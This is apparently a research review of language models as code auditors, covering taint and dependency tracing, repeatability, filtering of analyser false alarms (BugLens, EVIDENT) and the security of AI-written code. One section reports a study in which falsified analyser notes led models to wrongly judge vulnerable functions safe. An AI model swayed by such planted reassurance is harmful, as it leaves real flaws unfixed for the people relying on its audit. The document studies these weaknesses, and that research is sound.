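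With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit found 40 real bugs and raised 11 false alarms in 15 projects that averaged 251,000 lines. Each project took about 26 minutes and cost $2.54. LLMDFA needed 165 times as many prompts as RepoAudit on average, even when Guo and colleagues gave it only the functions on the faulty routes. Meta's analyser Infer found seven real bugs and raised two false alarms, but could process only eight of the projects.

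All the bugs were memory errors, such as using a pointer that may be null. Tracing a null value to the line that uses it is much like tracing untrusted text to a sink, but the results do not measure how well RepoAudit traces secrets or untrusted input.

Guo and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the two checks, it found the same 40 bugs but raised 38 false alarms. Without an instruction to first reduce each function to its relevant statements, it found only 21 bugs. That instruction amounts to asking for a rough slice of a single function, so even a fairly old model could slice well enough to improve its bug finding.

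Checks like these can also remove real flows. In `handle`, the step from line 8 up to line 7 follows execution order only because the loop repeats. A checker that went by line numbers would reject this step and turn a correct answer into a missed flow.

RepoAudit found all 21 of the bugs that earlier papers had reported in these projects. Those papers presented bug-finding tools, and the 21 exclude any bugs that those tools missed, so finding all of them does not establish perfect recall. When Guo and colleagues made the model's choice of words more random, RepoAudit found between 18 and 21 of the bugs. They say that RepoAudit is not sound, because it follows a value through at most four functions. It would miss a flow through five functions on every run, however well the model traced each function.

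### Letting the model search the repository

Human reviewers form a hypothesis and look for code that confirms or refutes it, rather than reading every function. Sun and Meng (2026) built a system called *DREA* that works this way. One model, the planner, generates the hypothesis and makes the final decision, while a smaller model searches the project's files for the evidence the planner specifies.

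They tested it on 100 Python functions with known flaws and on the repaired version of each. The counts below are all out of 100:

| Planner | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Both versions judged correctly | Flawed versions flagged for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 59 | 38 | 34 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 28 | 30 | 36 |

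Guessing at random would judge both versions correctly in 25 pairs, so these results are only somewhat better than chance. For the last column, another model, GPT-4.1, compared each explanation with the published description of the flaw. Two security researchers checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 96% and 94% of them.

DeepSeek flagged 27 more flawed functions than GPT-5.2, but each model explained 36 correctly. DeepSeek's higher recall therefore comes from flagging functions more readily, not from tracing better. A flag with a wrong explanation can still lead an auditor to the right function, but it may also lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

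Searching the rest of the project did help, as the same models flagged between 39 and 54 of the flawed functions without access to it. But more searching did not mean better answers, and DeepSeek used 37% more tokens on the flaws it missed than on those it found. When Sun and Meng had DeepSeek do both jobs, it flagged 64 of the repaired functions, perhaps because its context held so much raw code.

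The results by type of flaw are more encouraging for an information-flow audit. DeepSeek judged both versions correctly in nine of 13 pairs where untrusted text reached a web page, and in five of seven where it reached code that the program would run. Access-control flaws were much harder, with success rates of 20% or less for every planner. Those flaws usually consist of a missing check, which no chain of dependencies can lead to. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few pairs of each type.

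DREA also used a lot of tokens, between 0.35 and 1.56 million per function, although the small local model processed at least 93% of them. Because the planner started at the function in question, the test does not show whether it would have found that function among thousands of others.

An auditor can give a model a map of the connections in the code instead of having it search for them. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) added a graph from CodeQL that shows which functions call which and where data flows. With the graph and a more detailed prompt, the severity-weighted number of flaws found by a small model rose 86%. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in that experiment, the gain was 2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. A strong model may already work out most of these connections, or its remaining errors may have other causes.

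### Names, intentions and surface clues

A slicer would produce the same slice of `handle` if the argument `key` were called `colour`. A model can guess from the name that the value is secret, and can often tell what a function is for. This helps it find flaws that depend on what the programmer intended.

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list what a developer must have assumed when writing a function and then look for ways the assumptions could fail. It correctly explained 39 of 50 recently disclosed flaws. They judged that 21 of the 50 could not be expressed as a general pattern for a conventional analyser, and the model explained 15 of those. In one example, a function that cancels payments checks that the request comes from the right website but does not check who owns the payment. Every dependency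 in that function may be exactly as the programmer intended, so a slice would not reveal the flaw.

The model produced 310 findings, about eight for each known flaw it explained. Some of the other findings were probably real too. Liu and Böhme examined the first finding for each function and judged 37 of the 50 correct. Ten of the 13 false alarms arose because the problem was prevented by code in another function, which the model had not seen, so these errors come from missing context more than from faulty tracing. Adding other agents to debate and filter the findings cut the number to check to 2.8 per known flaw, but the remaining findings covered only 18 of the 50 known flaws.

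Clues can also mislead. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Claude models, five times each, on small JavaScript programs. One program builds a database query from untrusted text and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`. In all 25 runs, the model reported that an attacker could tamper with the database. But `dbQuery` only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to tamper with. Tracing the text into the body of `dbQuery` would have shown this.

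In another program, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw in a command that deletes records. This flaw is probably real, and Snyk's own analyser had missed it. Recognising familiar code patterns therefore produced a false alarm in one program and a valuable finding in the other. Similarly, *CoRE* found that leading models' answers were not robust when a program was rewritten without changing what it does.

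A false alarm like the one about `dbQuery` wastes a few minutes of an auditor's time. Code that looks safe is a greater danger, because surface clues don't reveal a hidden dependency. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, which ranged from about 12,000 to 352,000 lines of PHP. Each plugin contained a known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Each model reviewed each plugin three times with each of five prompts, for a total of 90 reviews per plugin.

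The models found three of the four flaws. All 90 reviews missed the fourth, in a plugin called Responsive Lightbox. It applies a standard escaping function to text from a visitor's comment, but it also rewrites the comment's HTML by pattern matching, and the rewriting makes an attack possible. In their recorded reasoning, the models that reached this code noticed the escaping and concluded that the text was safe. The feature is also off by default, which may have led some models to ignore it.

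A taint analyser that listed the escaping function as a sanitiser would make the same mistake. A slicer would report that the page depends on the comment, because it doesn't treat any function as a sanitiser. An auditor would still have to notice that the escaping is inadequate, but the slice would at least include the dependency.

Neef and colleagues also ran the free edition of Semgrep with three public rule sets. It reported 19 issues, none of which was a known flaw, though they note that better rules might have found more. This shows that models can find flaws that a common free tool misses, but it provides little evidence about slicing, because Semgrep mostly matches patterns in code.

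The models' successes were among more than 1,600 findings in 360 reports, including 48 in one report. Nobody checked most of the findings, so the models' precision is unknown. Two of the five prompts also named the type of flaw to look for, which improved the results. An auditor could get the same benefit by running a separate review for each common type.

### Running the review again

Each of the six models found the known flaws in between 35% and 63% of its reviews, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing best. Repeating reviews would solve this only if the misses were largely due to chance. A flaw that a model finds half the time should turn up within a few attempts, but no model found one of the four flaws in 90 reviews. Reviews succeeded 62% of the time on the other three, so chance cannot explain those 90 failures.

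Neef and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same result in all three runs with the same plugin and prompt. The two Qwen models did so in 50% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. But Gemini found the known flaw in only 48% of its reviews, so much of its consistency came from missing the same flaws every time.

The results from Snyk show a similar split between stable and unstable answers. When a Claude model matched one of the analyser's findings, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. In the largest program, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting missed every flaw involving file paths in all five runs. Tal and colleagues say that models tended to report one example of a repeated flaw and leave out the rest. This is a serious fault in an audit that has to cover every sink, and running the model again would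 not have corrected it. However, Snyk sells the analyser whose findings served as the answer key, and nobody independently confirmed that they were complete or correct.

The most detailed measurement of repeatability comes from *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026). Its system uses fixed rules, based on past flaws, to select suspicious places in the code, and a model then judges each one. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge the same 8,115 places in the image library Pillow ten times:

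| Runs combined | Share of all 243 findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 100% |

Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, but the lists differed. Only 56 findings appeared in all ten runs, and 55 appeared in just one. Wu and colleagues estimate that further runs would bring the number of distinct findings to about 300. They did not confirm the findings by running the code, so many may be false alarms.

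The errors were not independent. The model judged the places in small batches, and when its verdict on one place changed between runs, its verdicts on others in the same batch tended to change too. The correlation was 0.71 within a batch and almost zero between batches, so smaller batches should make repeated runs more useful.

Repeating a run can still be worth the cost. One run with GPT-5 mini cost about $161, against $900 for GPT-5.5, and the two produced similar numbers of findings. Ten runs of the small model covered at least 97% of what any of the three stronger OpenAI models found in a single run. Switching to a different model can also help. When Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed a production program with 24 combinations of model and software, 14.3% of the confirmed flaws were found by only one model.

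### How much the reviews leave out

To measure completeness, a test needs a list of flaws that does not come from the reviewer under test. RepoAudit also found 185 new bugs in nine other projects, and developers have confirmed or fixed 174. Those finds show that it is useful, but not how many bugs it missed. Liu and Böhme's system and DREA both received the flawed function in advance, so their results measure judgement more than search. Neef and colleagues used only four known flaws. The 80 Android flows are better evidence, and LLMDFA missed 39% of them, though it ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

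Galea Curmi and Wilde used newer models and a program whose flaws were not yet public, so the models could not have remembered them from published reports. All 24 combinations together found 265 confirmed flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of these in two runs. That percentage probably overstates the share of the program's flaws it found, since the 265 exclude any flaw that all the models missed.

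Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using old versions of programs whose flaws were discovered later. For Pillow, they had 21 such flaws. A typical run found one, and ten runs together found four. But only five of the 21 reached the model. The rules did not select 14 others, eight of them because no rule covered that type of flaw, and an automatic filter discarded the remaining two. Perfect tracing by the model would therefore have raised the ten-run total only from four to five.

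The same study compared five review systems on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, which had 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. Wu and colleagues' own system found the most, 33 (52%). An OpenAI system with GPT-5.5 found 22, an Anthropic system with Claude Opus 4.8 found 15, and a Visa system with the same Claude model found three. Together, the five systems found 43 flaws and missed 21. Wu and colleagues counted a flaw as found if a report named the right function, even if it gave the wrong reason, so the true rates may be lower.

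Some of those 21 misses were unrelated to tracing. Four of the flaws were in files that none of the systems could parse. Another was the reuse of a number that should be different for each encrypted message, which is a fault in the program's behaviour over time. A slicer would not have flagged that flaw either, unless someone had known to ask about the number.

These results make it very unlikely that a single review by a model will find every flaw in a large program. Repeated reviews find more flaws but still miss some. Many flaws are missed because the reviewer never examined the code, lacked a rule or made wrong assumptions about context, as also happens with conventional analysers, and the results do not show that tracing errors are the main cause. None of these studies ran a program slicer on the same code, so they cannot show how many of the missed flaws a slicer would have found.

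Newer models will probably do better, but greater hacking ability does not necessarily mean more complete reviews. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at attacking software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The wolfSSL test fits this assessment. Nine of its 64 flaws came from Anthropic's disclosures of Mythos's findings, and systems built on other models found eight of them.

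## Why confirming a dependency is easier than ruling one out

An auditor needs only one example to prove that a secret can reach an output, but has to account for every possible run to prove that it can't. When a reviewer misses a flaw and reports that the code is safe, that report is therefore hard to check.

### One pair of runs or every pair

In `handle`, confirming that the key influences the log means finding a request r and two keys k₁ and k₂ that produce different log entries:

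L(r, k₁) ≠ L(r, k₂)

Running the earlier request "a/b" with the keys "A7f2" and "K7f2" shows that the log entry depends on the key, because the two entries differ. This is true even if a model guessed the keys or chose them for a mistaken reason. If the model suggests two keys that give the same entry, such as "B7f2" and "K7f2", the auditor has wasted only two runs.

When the auditor can't run the program, perhaps because it needs special hardware, they can check the trace link by link. This is somewhat weaker evidence than a pair of runs, because every link can be correct even if the chain as a whole never changes the output.

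To show that the key does *not* influence which file opens, the auditor has to establish that

F(r, k₁) = F(r, k₂) for every request r and every pair of keys k₁ and k₂.

There are 62⁴ = 14,776,336 possible keys of four letters and digits, and no limit on the number of requests. Suppose someone adds a line just before line 12:

```
11      log(tag)
11a     if key == "Q7f2": path = "/srv/index"
12      return open(path)
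```

The key now influences the path, but only one key in 14.8 million changes it. An auditor who tried 1,000 random keys would have about a 0.007% chance of including that one, so all 1,000 runs would almost always open the same file.

A slicer finds this dependency no matter how rare the key is, because line 12 now has a data dependence on line 11a, which tests the key.

A model reviewer can also read line 11a, but it might overlook the line and explain that the path comes only from the request, while the key only selects the log tag. That explanation would be correct for the original function and just as convincing for the changed one. Because it doesn't mention line 11a, the auditor could find the mistake only by rereading the function.

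### Models that dismiss warnings

Developers often ask models for this harder kind of judgement, because they use models to dismiss an analyser's false alarms. Dismissing an alarm means claiming that no run of the program can cause the reported error. Models could save developers a lot of time here. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm, and that at least three quarters of the alarms are false.

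One of the more careful systems for this job is BugLens, which Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, tested in April 2025. They started from the warnings of Suture, a taint analyser for device drivers, the parts of an operating system that control hardware. On Android's drivers, Suture gave 251 warnings, of which only 24 were real bugs. BugLens takes a model through four questions about each warning:

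1. If an attacker could set the marked value to anything, and no check stood in the way, could it do harm?
2. What conditions must hold for the program to reach the dangerous operation?
3. What checks does the value pass on the way, and when does each one apply?
4. Do those checks prevent the harm?

The model can look up other parts of the code as it works. BugLens puts the questions several times and takes the majority answer.

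With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens dismissed 218 of the 227 false alarms and kept all 24 real bugs, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. Human reviewers in the original Suture study had wrongly dismissed four of those 24 bugs.

Other models did much worse. Li and colleagues compared six of them on 120 warnings from Android's sound drivers, 22 of which were real bugs. They also tried simply asking each model whether the warning was real:

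| Model | Simple question: real bugs lost | Simple question: false alarms kept | BugLens: real bugs lost | BugLens: false alarms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

BugLens made fewer errors of both kinds than the simple question did with o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. With o1, it missed far fewer real bugs and raised the same number of false alarms, but with Gemini and Claude it missed more real bugs. Li and colleagues think these two models become overconfident once they find something that looks like a safety check. The perfect score for o3-mini needs some caution because the researchers made it their main model after it did best on these warnings. Individual o3-mini answers also missed some bugs, though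 the majority vote corrected those misses.

Some of the missed bugs involved checks that work only under certain conditions. In a simplified example from the study, a function reduces a number to the size of an array, but only if a configuration option is on. Anyone who notices the reduction but not the option will conclude that the number is always safe.

Models also confused testing a value with replacing it. Suppose a program sets u to v + 1. If the program then stops whenever u is negative, v must be at least −1 in any run that continues. If the program instead replaces u with the nearest number between 0 and 100, v can still be anything. A model that treats the replacement as a test will wrongly conclude that a later use of v is safe.

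### False reassurance

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested directly whether models accept reassurance more readily than warnings. They gave models functions written in C and C++, along with notes from an analyser, some of which they had falsified. A false assurance might be that line 12 checks whether an index is negative, when that line only returns an error code. A false alarm might be that a repaired function lacks a check that it has.

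The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. On 67 repaired functions, false alarms raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because they made it look for the check, which it then found.

False assurances also lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. Some models resisted them, but mainly because they flagged nearly every function as vulnerable regardless of the notes.

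These false assurances were easy to refute because each one named a line the model could read, so the difficulty of ruling out a dependency in every run can't explain why models accepted them. A model seems to stop looking once it has a reason to classify the code as safe. Checking each note in a separate request before the review raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

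### A negative number that passes the guard

An Android audio driver contains a bug that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, use it to show how convincing a wrong dismissal can be. Simplified, the code looks like this, where `value` is a list of numbers that a user's program supplies:

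```
int items[16];
if (value[0] > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = value[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
```

The array `items` has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The second line rejects any number above 16, so n seems to be at most 16 and the loop seems to stop at place 15. Because the guard is right next to the loop, a reader would naturally conclude that the warning is a false alarm.

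But `value[0]` is a 64-bit number and n has only 32 bits. An attacker can send −(2³² − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. This is less than 16, so it passes the guard. When the program stores it in n, only the lowest 32 bits fit, which has the same effect as adding 2³²:

−(2³² − 17) + 2³² = 17

So n is 17, and the loop writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the array. With −(2³² − 1000), n would be 1000 and the loop would run much further.

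The attacker's number proves that the bug is real, and anyone can check it with one subtraction. The argument for dismissing the warning has to hold for all 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, but it is wrong for roughly half of those that pass the guard. The declarations that show this are in a different file from the loop.

### A model builds the test and an analyser decides

Three of the researchers behind BugLens also worked on EVIDENT, the system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*. In EVIDENT, the model writes a harness, a small program that creates the objects a piece of driver code needs and then calls that code. A conventional analyser, rather than the model, then examines the harness together with the driver code and determines whether the error described in a warning can occur.

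The analyser is Eva, part of the Frama-C platform for C programs. It works out a range of values for each variable. If Eva is working correctly, the range includes every value the variable could have, but it may also include values the variable can never have. Eva needs the harness because running it precisely on a whole operating system kernel would be impractical.

EVIDENT processes each warning in five steps:

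1. It takes the source, the sink, the trace and the chain of function calls from the analyser that gave the warning. The model can't change any of these.
2. The model chooses a function in the chain as the starting point and writes the harness. If it starts late, it may skip checks made by earlier functions, but this only lets in more inputs. It can keep a false alarm but can't hide a bug.
3. Every number that the harness supplies must have the full range of its type. The model chooses where to put an input and has no say over its range.
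4. Software checks the harness for three kinds of mistake and sends any failure back to the model to repair.
5. Eva analyses the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness passes all the checks and Eva rules out the error. In every other case it keeps the warning.

The third step is essential in the audio driver. A model might reasonably write a harness that limits user input to numbers from 0 to 16. Eva would then compute that n is at most 16 and that every write stays within the array, which is wrong for the driver even though it is correct for the harness. With the full 64-bit range, Eva finds that negative numbers pass the guard and that n can have any 32-bit value, so EVIDENT keeps the warning.

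The checks in the fourth step look for other ways in which a harness could conceal a bug:

| Check | Mistake | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | The set-up code excludes some inputs | A line returned early if an index was too large |
| Sink reached | The analysis stops before the suspicious operation | An object had the wrong layout, which caused an earlier error |
| Trace reached | The program bypasses part of the reported trace | A missing function made the driver use a fallback |

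In all three examples, Eva could report no error at the sink although it had never analysed the case that mattered.

### What happened when the model had the last word

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were real bugs. They compared it with BugLens and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source. They left out BugLens's first question, about how much harm an error could do, because this test concerned only whether an error can occur.

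| Model | System | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
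| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

With each of the four models, EVIDENT dismissed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and missed no real bugs. With GPT-5.5, the systems that let the model decide were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT, but they missed between 27.5% and 45% of the real bugs. Codex missed 18 real bugs, and still missed 11 when told to be careful.

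When the weaker models failed, they mostly caused EVIDENT to leave warnings undecided, not to lose bugs. GPT-5.4 mini often couldn't produce an acceptable harness, and EVIDENT left 47 of its 200 warnings for someone to inspect.

EVIDENT kept 58 false alarms even with GPT-5.5. In 22 of them, the code contained the necessary safety check, but Eva could not prove that the check was sufficient. In another 21, the harness replaced a function with a simplified version that omitted a limit the real function imposes. Each warning took about ten minutes of computing and cost about $0.50, compared with $1.20 for Codex.

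The researchers also ran EVIDENT with some of its restrictions removed, using GPT-5.5 each time:

| Range of the inputs | Harness checked | Final decision | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | No | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Full range of the type | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full range of the type | Yes | The model, with Eva's results | 98 | 4 |
| Full range of the type | Yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

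Most of the protection came from the full input ranges, since the model had chosen too narrow a range in eight of the nine losses in the top row. The harness checks saved only one more bug with GPT-5.5, but they probably matter more with weaker models. Six of the harnesses those models built for real bugs failed a check, and the models could not repair them. Without the checks, Eva might have cleared some of these bugs.

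When the final decision went back to the model, it missed four bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases the model was wrong about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it discounted Eva's alarm. It also dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than Eva did, so letting the model overrule the analyser had no benefit in this test.

### How much zero losses in 40 can show

A system that loses a small share of real bugs could easily lose none in a test of 40. If it loses each bug with probability p, independently, the chance that it loses none is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

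p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

so the result is compatible with a true loss rate of about 7%. Running four models doesn't turn the test into one of 160 bugs, because all four had the same 40.

The real uncertainty is probably greater. Of the 40 bugs, 39 came from Suture, all in sound drivers and one other group of drivers, and bugs in similar code tend to resemble each other. The researchers also developed the three harness checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The checks therefore cover the mistakes that a model made on these warnings, and a model may make different mistakes on other code.

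The labels could be wrong too. If one of the 160 "false alarms" is really a bug, dismissing it counted as a success in the test. This is plausible, since people had already dismissed several real bugs in these drivers.

The comparison between the systems still holds. Even the most careful version of Codex lost 11 bugs that EVIDENT kept, and EVIDENT lost none that Codex kept. If both were equally likely to lose a bug, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 tests.

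More fundamentally, the checks don't prove that the harness preserves every run that could cause the error. The range check tests each input separately. Suppose the model adds a line that returns early unless input a is at most input b. Each input can still have any value of its type, so the harness passes the check, but the early return excludes about half of all combinations from the analysis. The trace check shows that the analysis can reach the reported lines, but not that a single run passes through them in order. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to build a good harness and exclude deliberate attempts to get round the checks.

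People make the same kinds of mistake. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) describes a harness that engineers wrote for FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The harness fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value, so the analysis covered only 10.76% of the code. The researchers then wrote their own harnesses and reintroduced 89 known memory defects into four operating systems. These harnesses exposed 66 of the defects, and exposed another eight only after the researchers changed a harness, for example to include a second source file. Some of these failures occurred because the study's tool examines a limited number of loop repetitions, which would not affect Eva in the same way. Leaving out a source file could affect any analyser.

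EVIDENT also misses any flow that the analyser supplying its warnings misses, because it builds harnesses only for reported flows. It covers less than a full information-flow audit, since it checks only whether untrusted input can cause a memory or integer error, which a single run can demonstrate. To rule out the leak of a secret, a harness would have to compare two runs with different keys.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

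In these tests, accuracy is the share of warnings that a system handles correctly:

accuracy = (real bugs kept + false alarms dismissed) / all warnings

Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed bug and a wasted inspection, so when most warnings are false, a system can score well by dismissing nearly all of them. Dismissing all 200 warnings in the EVIDENT test would be 80% accurate, better than every system in the table, but would miss all 40 bugs.

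Du and colleagues tested LineVul, an older learned detector, on 433 alarms at Tencent. It dismissed every alarm and was still 76% accurate, because 328 of the alarms were false.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) shows that accuracy can fail to distinguish a cautious system from a useless one. Xiong and Zhang gave coding agents 50 CodeQL warnings, 19 of them genuine, about real Java projects. DeepSeek Chat, running in an agent program called OpenHands, kept every genuine warning and dismissed 12 of the 31 false alarms, for an accuracy of 62%. Dismissing all 50 warnings would have given the same accuracy. GPT-5 in the same program was 70.8% accurate but dismissed two thirds of the genuine warnings.

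A better comparison weighs the inspection time saved against the real bugs lost. With GPT-5.5, BugLens dismissed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT and lost 14 more real bugs. If each inspection takes 20 minutes, the upper figure from Tencent, BugLens saves 500 minutes, or about 36 minutes for each additional bug lost. BugLens is therefore the better choice only if a lost bug takes up less than 36 minutes of someone's time, and a security flaw in a phone's operating system takes up far more.

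Rewriting the analyser's rules can also lose real flaws. The refined CodeQL queries in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* removed 81.8% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed, but also one of the eight real flaws in the data. An auditor can at least read a rule to see what it will discard.

Missing some bugs is acceptable when the aim is to find bugs that would otherwise go unfixed. The best method at Tencent gave models information from static analysis about the conditions on each path. It dismissed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. Developers who would never read 433 alarms might well read the hundred or so that remain, and they would fix most of the bugs. But 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs would be among the dismissed alarms, so an auditor could not use the dismissals as evidence that the rest of the code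 is safe.

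## What changes when a model wrote the code

A slicer gives the same slice of `handle` whether a person or a language model wrote it, because dependence is a property of the program. Authorship can still affect an audit, because models produce code faster than people can check it and may introduce different kinds of flaws than people do. A model reviewer may also overlook the same things as the model that wrote the code.

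Little of the evidence on model reviewers concerns AI-written code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes growing evidence that models can find exploitable flaws in human-written code. It argues that this skill should carry over to generated code, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measured result.

### How AI-written code differs

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects with versions that models wrote from descriptions of those functions. Across 787,562 pairs, the models' versions had about half as many lines and half as much branching. Such code should be easier for a model to trace, since models made more errors in CORE when a function had more conditions and loops. But some of the conditions missing from the models' versions may be safety checks.

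In Python and Java, Semgrep reported more security warnings, and more severe ones, for the models' versions than for the human ones. In C, it reported more high-severity warnings for the human versions. Nobody confirmed that any of these warnings were real flaws.

The differences nearly disappear in code that developers have adopted. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GitHub code whose comments credit a model with code of similar size from the same projects, written before each project's first known use of AI. The two groups had similar control-flow and data-flow graphs, which is the best available evidence that AI-written code is no harder to trace. One likely reason for the similarity is that developers edit a model's suggestions before saving them.

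CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. But nearly half the alerts in each group were about unused or ineffective code, and the rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical (0.514 and 0.52).

AI-written code may repeat the same flaws more often than human-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports near-identical insecure templates in unrelated GitHub projects. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026), five open models gave consistent results on 65.5% of prompts, so they often passed or failed the same security checks. One new analyser rule could therefore catch a flaw in many projects, but a reviewer that doesn't recognise the template could miss every copy.

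Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found similar repetition on a very small scale. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each wrote three office scripts, and nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three tools. Claude Code was the only reviewer, and the researchers told it to list no more than five flaws per script. It listed five for each of the nine scripts, so the total of 45 reflects the limit rather than the number of flaws in the scripts.

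### Secrets in AI-written code

The available figures on secrets mostly concern hard-coded ones, such as a password typed into a source file. A scanner can find these by searching the text, without tracing data flow. It would not find the leak in `handle`, where the key never appears in the code.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits scanned rose by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. But SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits.

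These counts come from a vendor and depend on its methods. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites an earlier GitGuardian total of 23.8 million for 2024, but the new report puts that year's total at about 21 million. Measured against the earlier total, the increase in 2025 would be 21% instead of 34%. The same paper notes that a secret may no longer have worked when it was found.

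Other studies give conflicting results on whether models make the problem worse. Mao and colleagues found fewer hard-coded secrets in AI-written code than in the matching human code. But in the metamorphic testing study, 79.1% of the code checked for hard-coded credentials failed, while 11.5% failed the check for unsafe database queries. That study used unedited answers to prompts from a security benchmark, and a model asked for a short, self-contained program may have nowhere to put a password except in the code. Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had kept, and GitGuardian counted whole commits, so all three results may be correct.

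None of them shows how often AI-written code lets a secret influence a log or a web page through a chain of dependencies. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a review from November 2026, finds no benchmark that measures secret leakage under realistic development conditions. It also notes that a coding agent can reveal a secret in temporary output while it works. Even a perfect slice of the finished program would not show this kind of leak.

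### Static checks on AI-written code

The most detailed test of analysers on AI-written code comes from *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks, then scanned the programs with Semgrep and Bandit, a security scanner for Python. They judged security separately from the scanners. They used the security tests that come with SecEvalPlus, ran BaxBench's real attacks against small web applications, and had another model judge whether each RiskyPy program was secure.

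The results below are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. They cover only programs that worked, and the counts follow from the published percentages:

| Benchmark | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2.3%) |
| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (35.7%) |
| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86.1%) |

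On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs from any of the three models. On BaxBench, applications that withstood the attacks were slightly more likely to have an alert than those that did not. The high detection rate on RiskyPy is misleading because its makers chose tasks on which these scanners raise alerts. The scanners also flagged most of the secure programs there.

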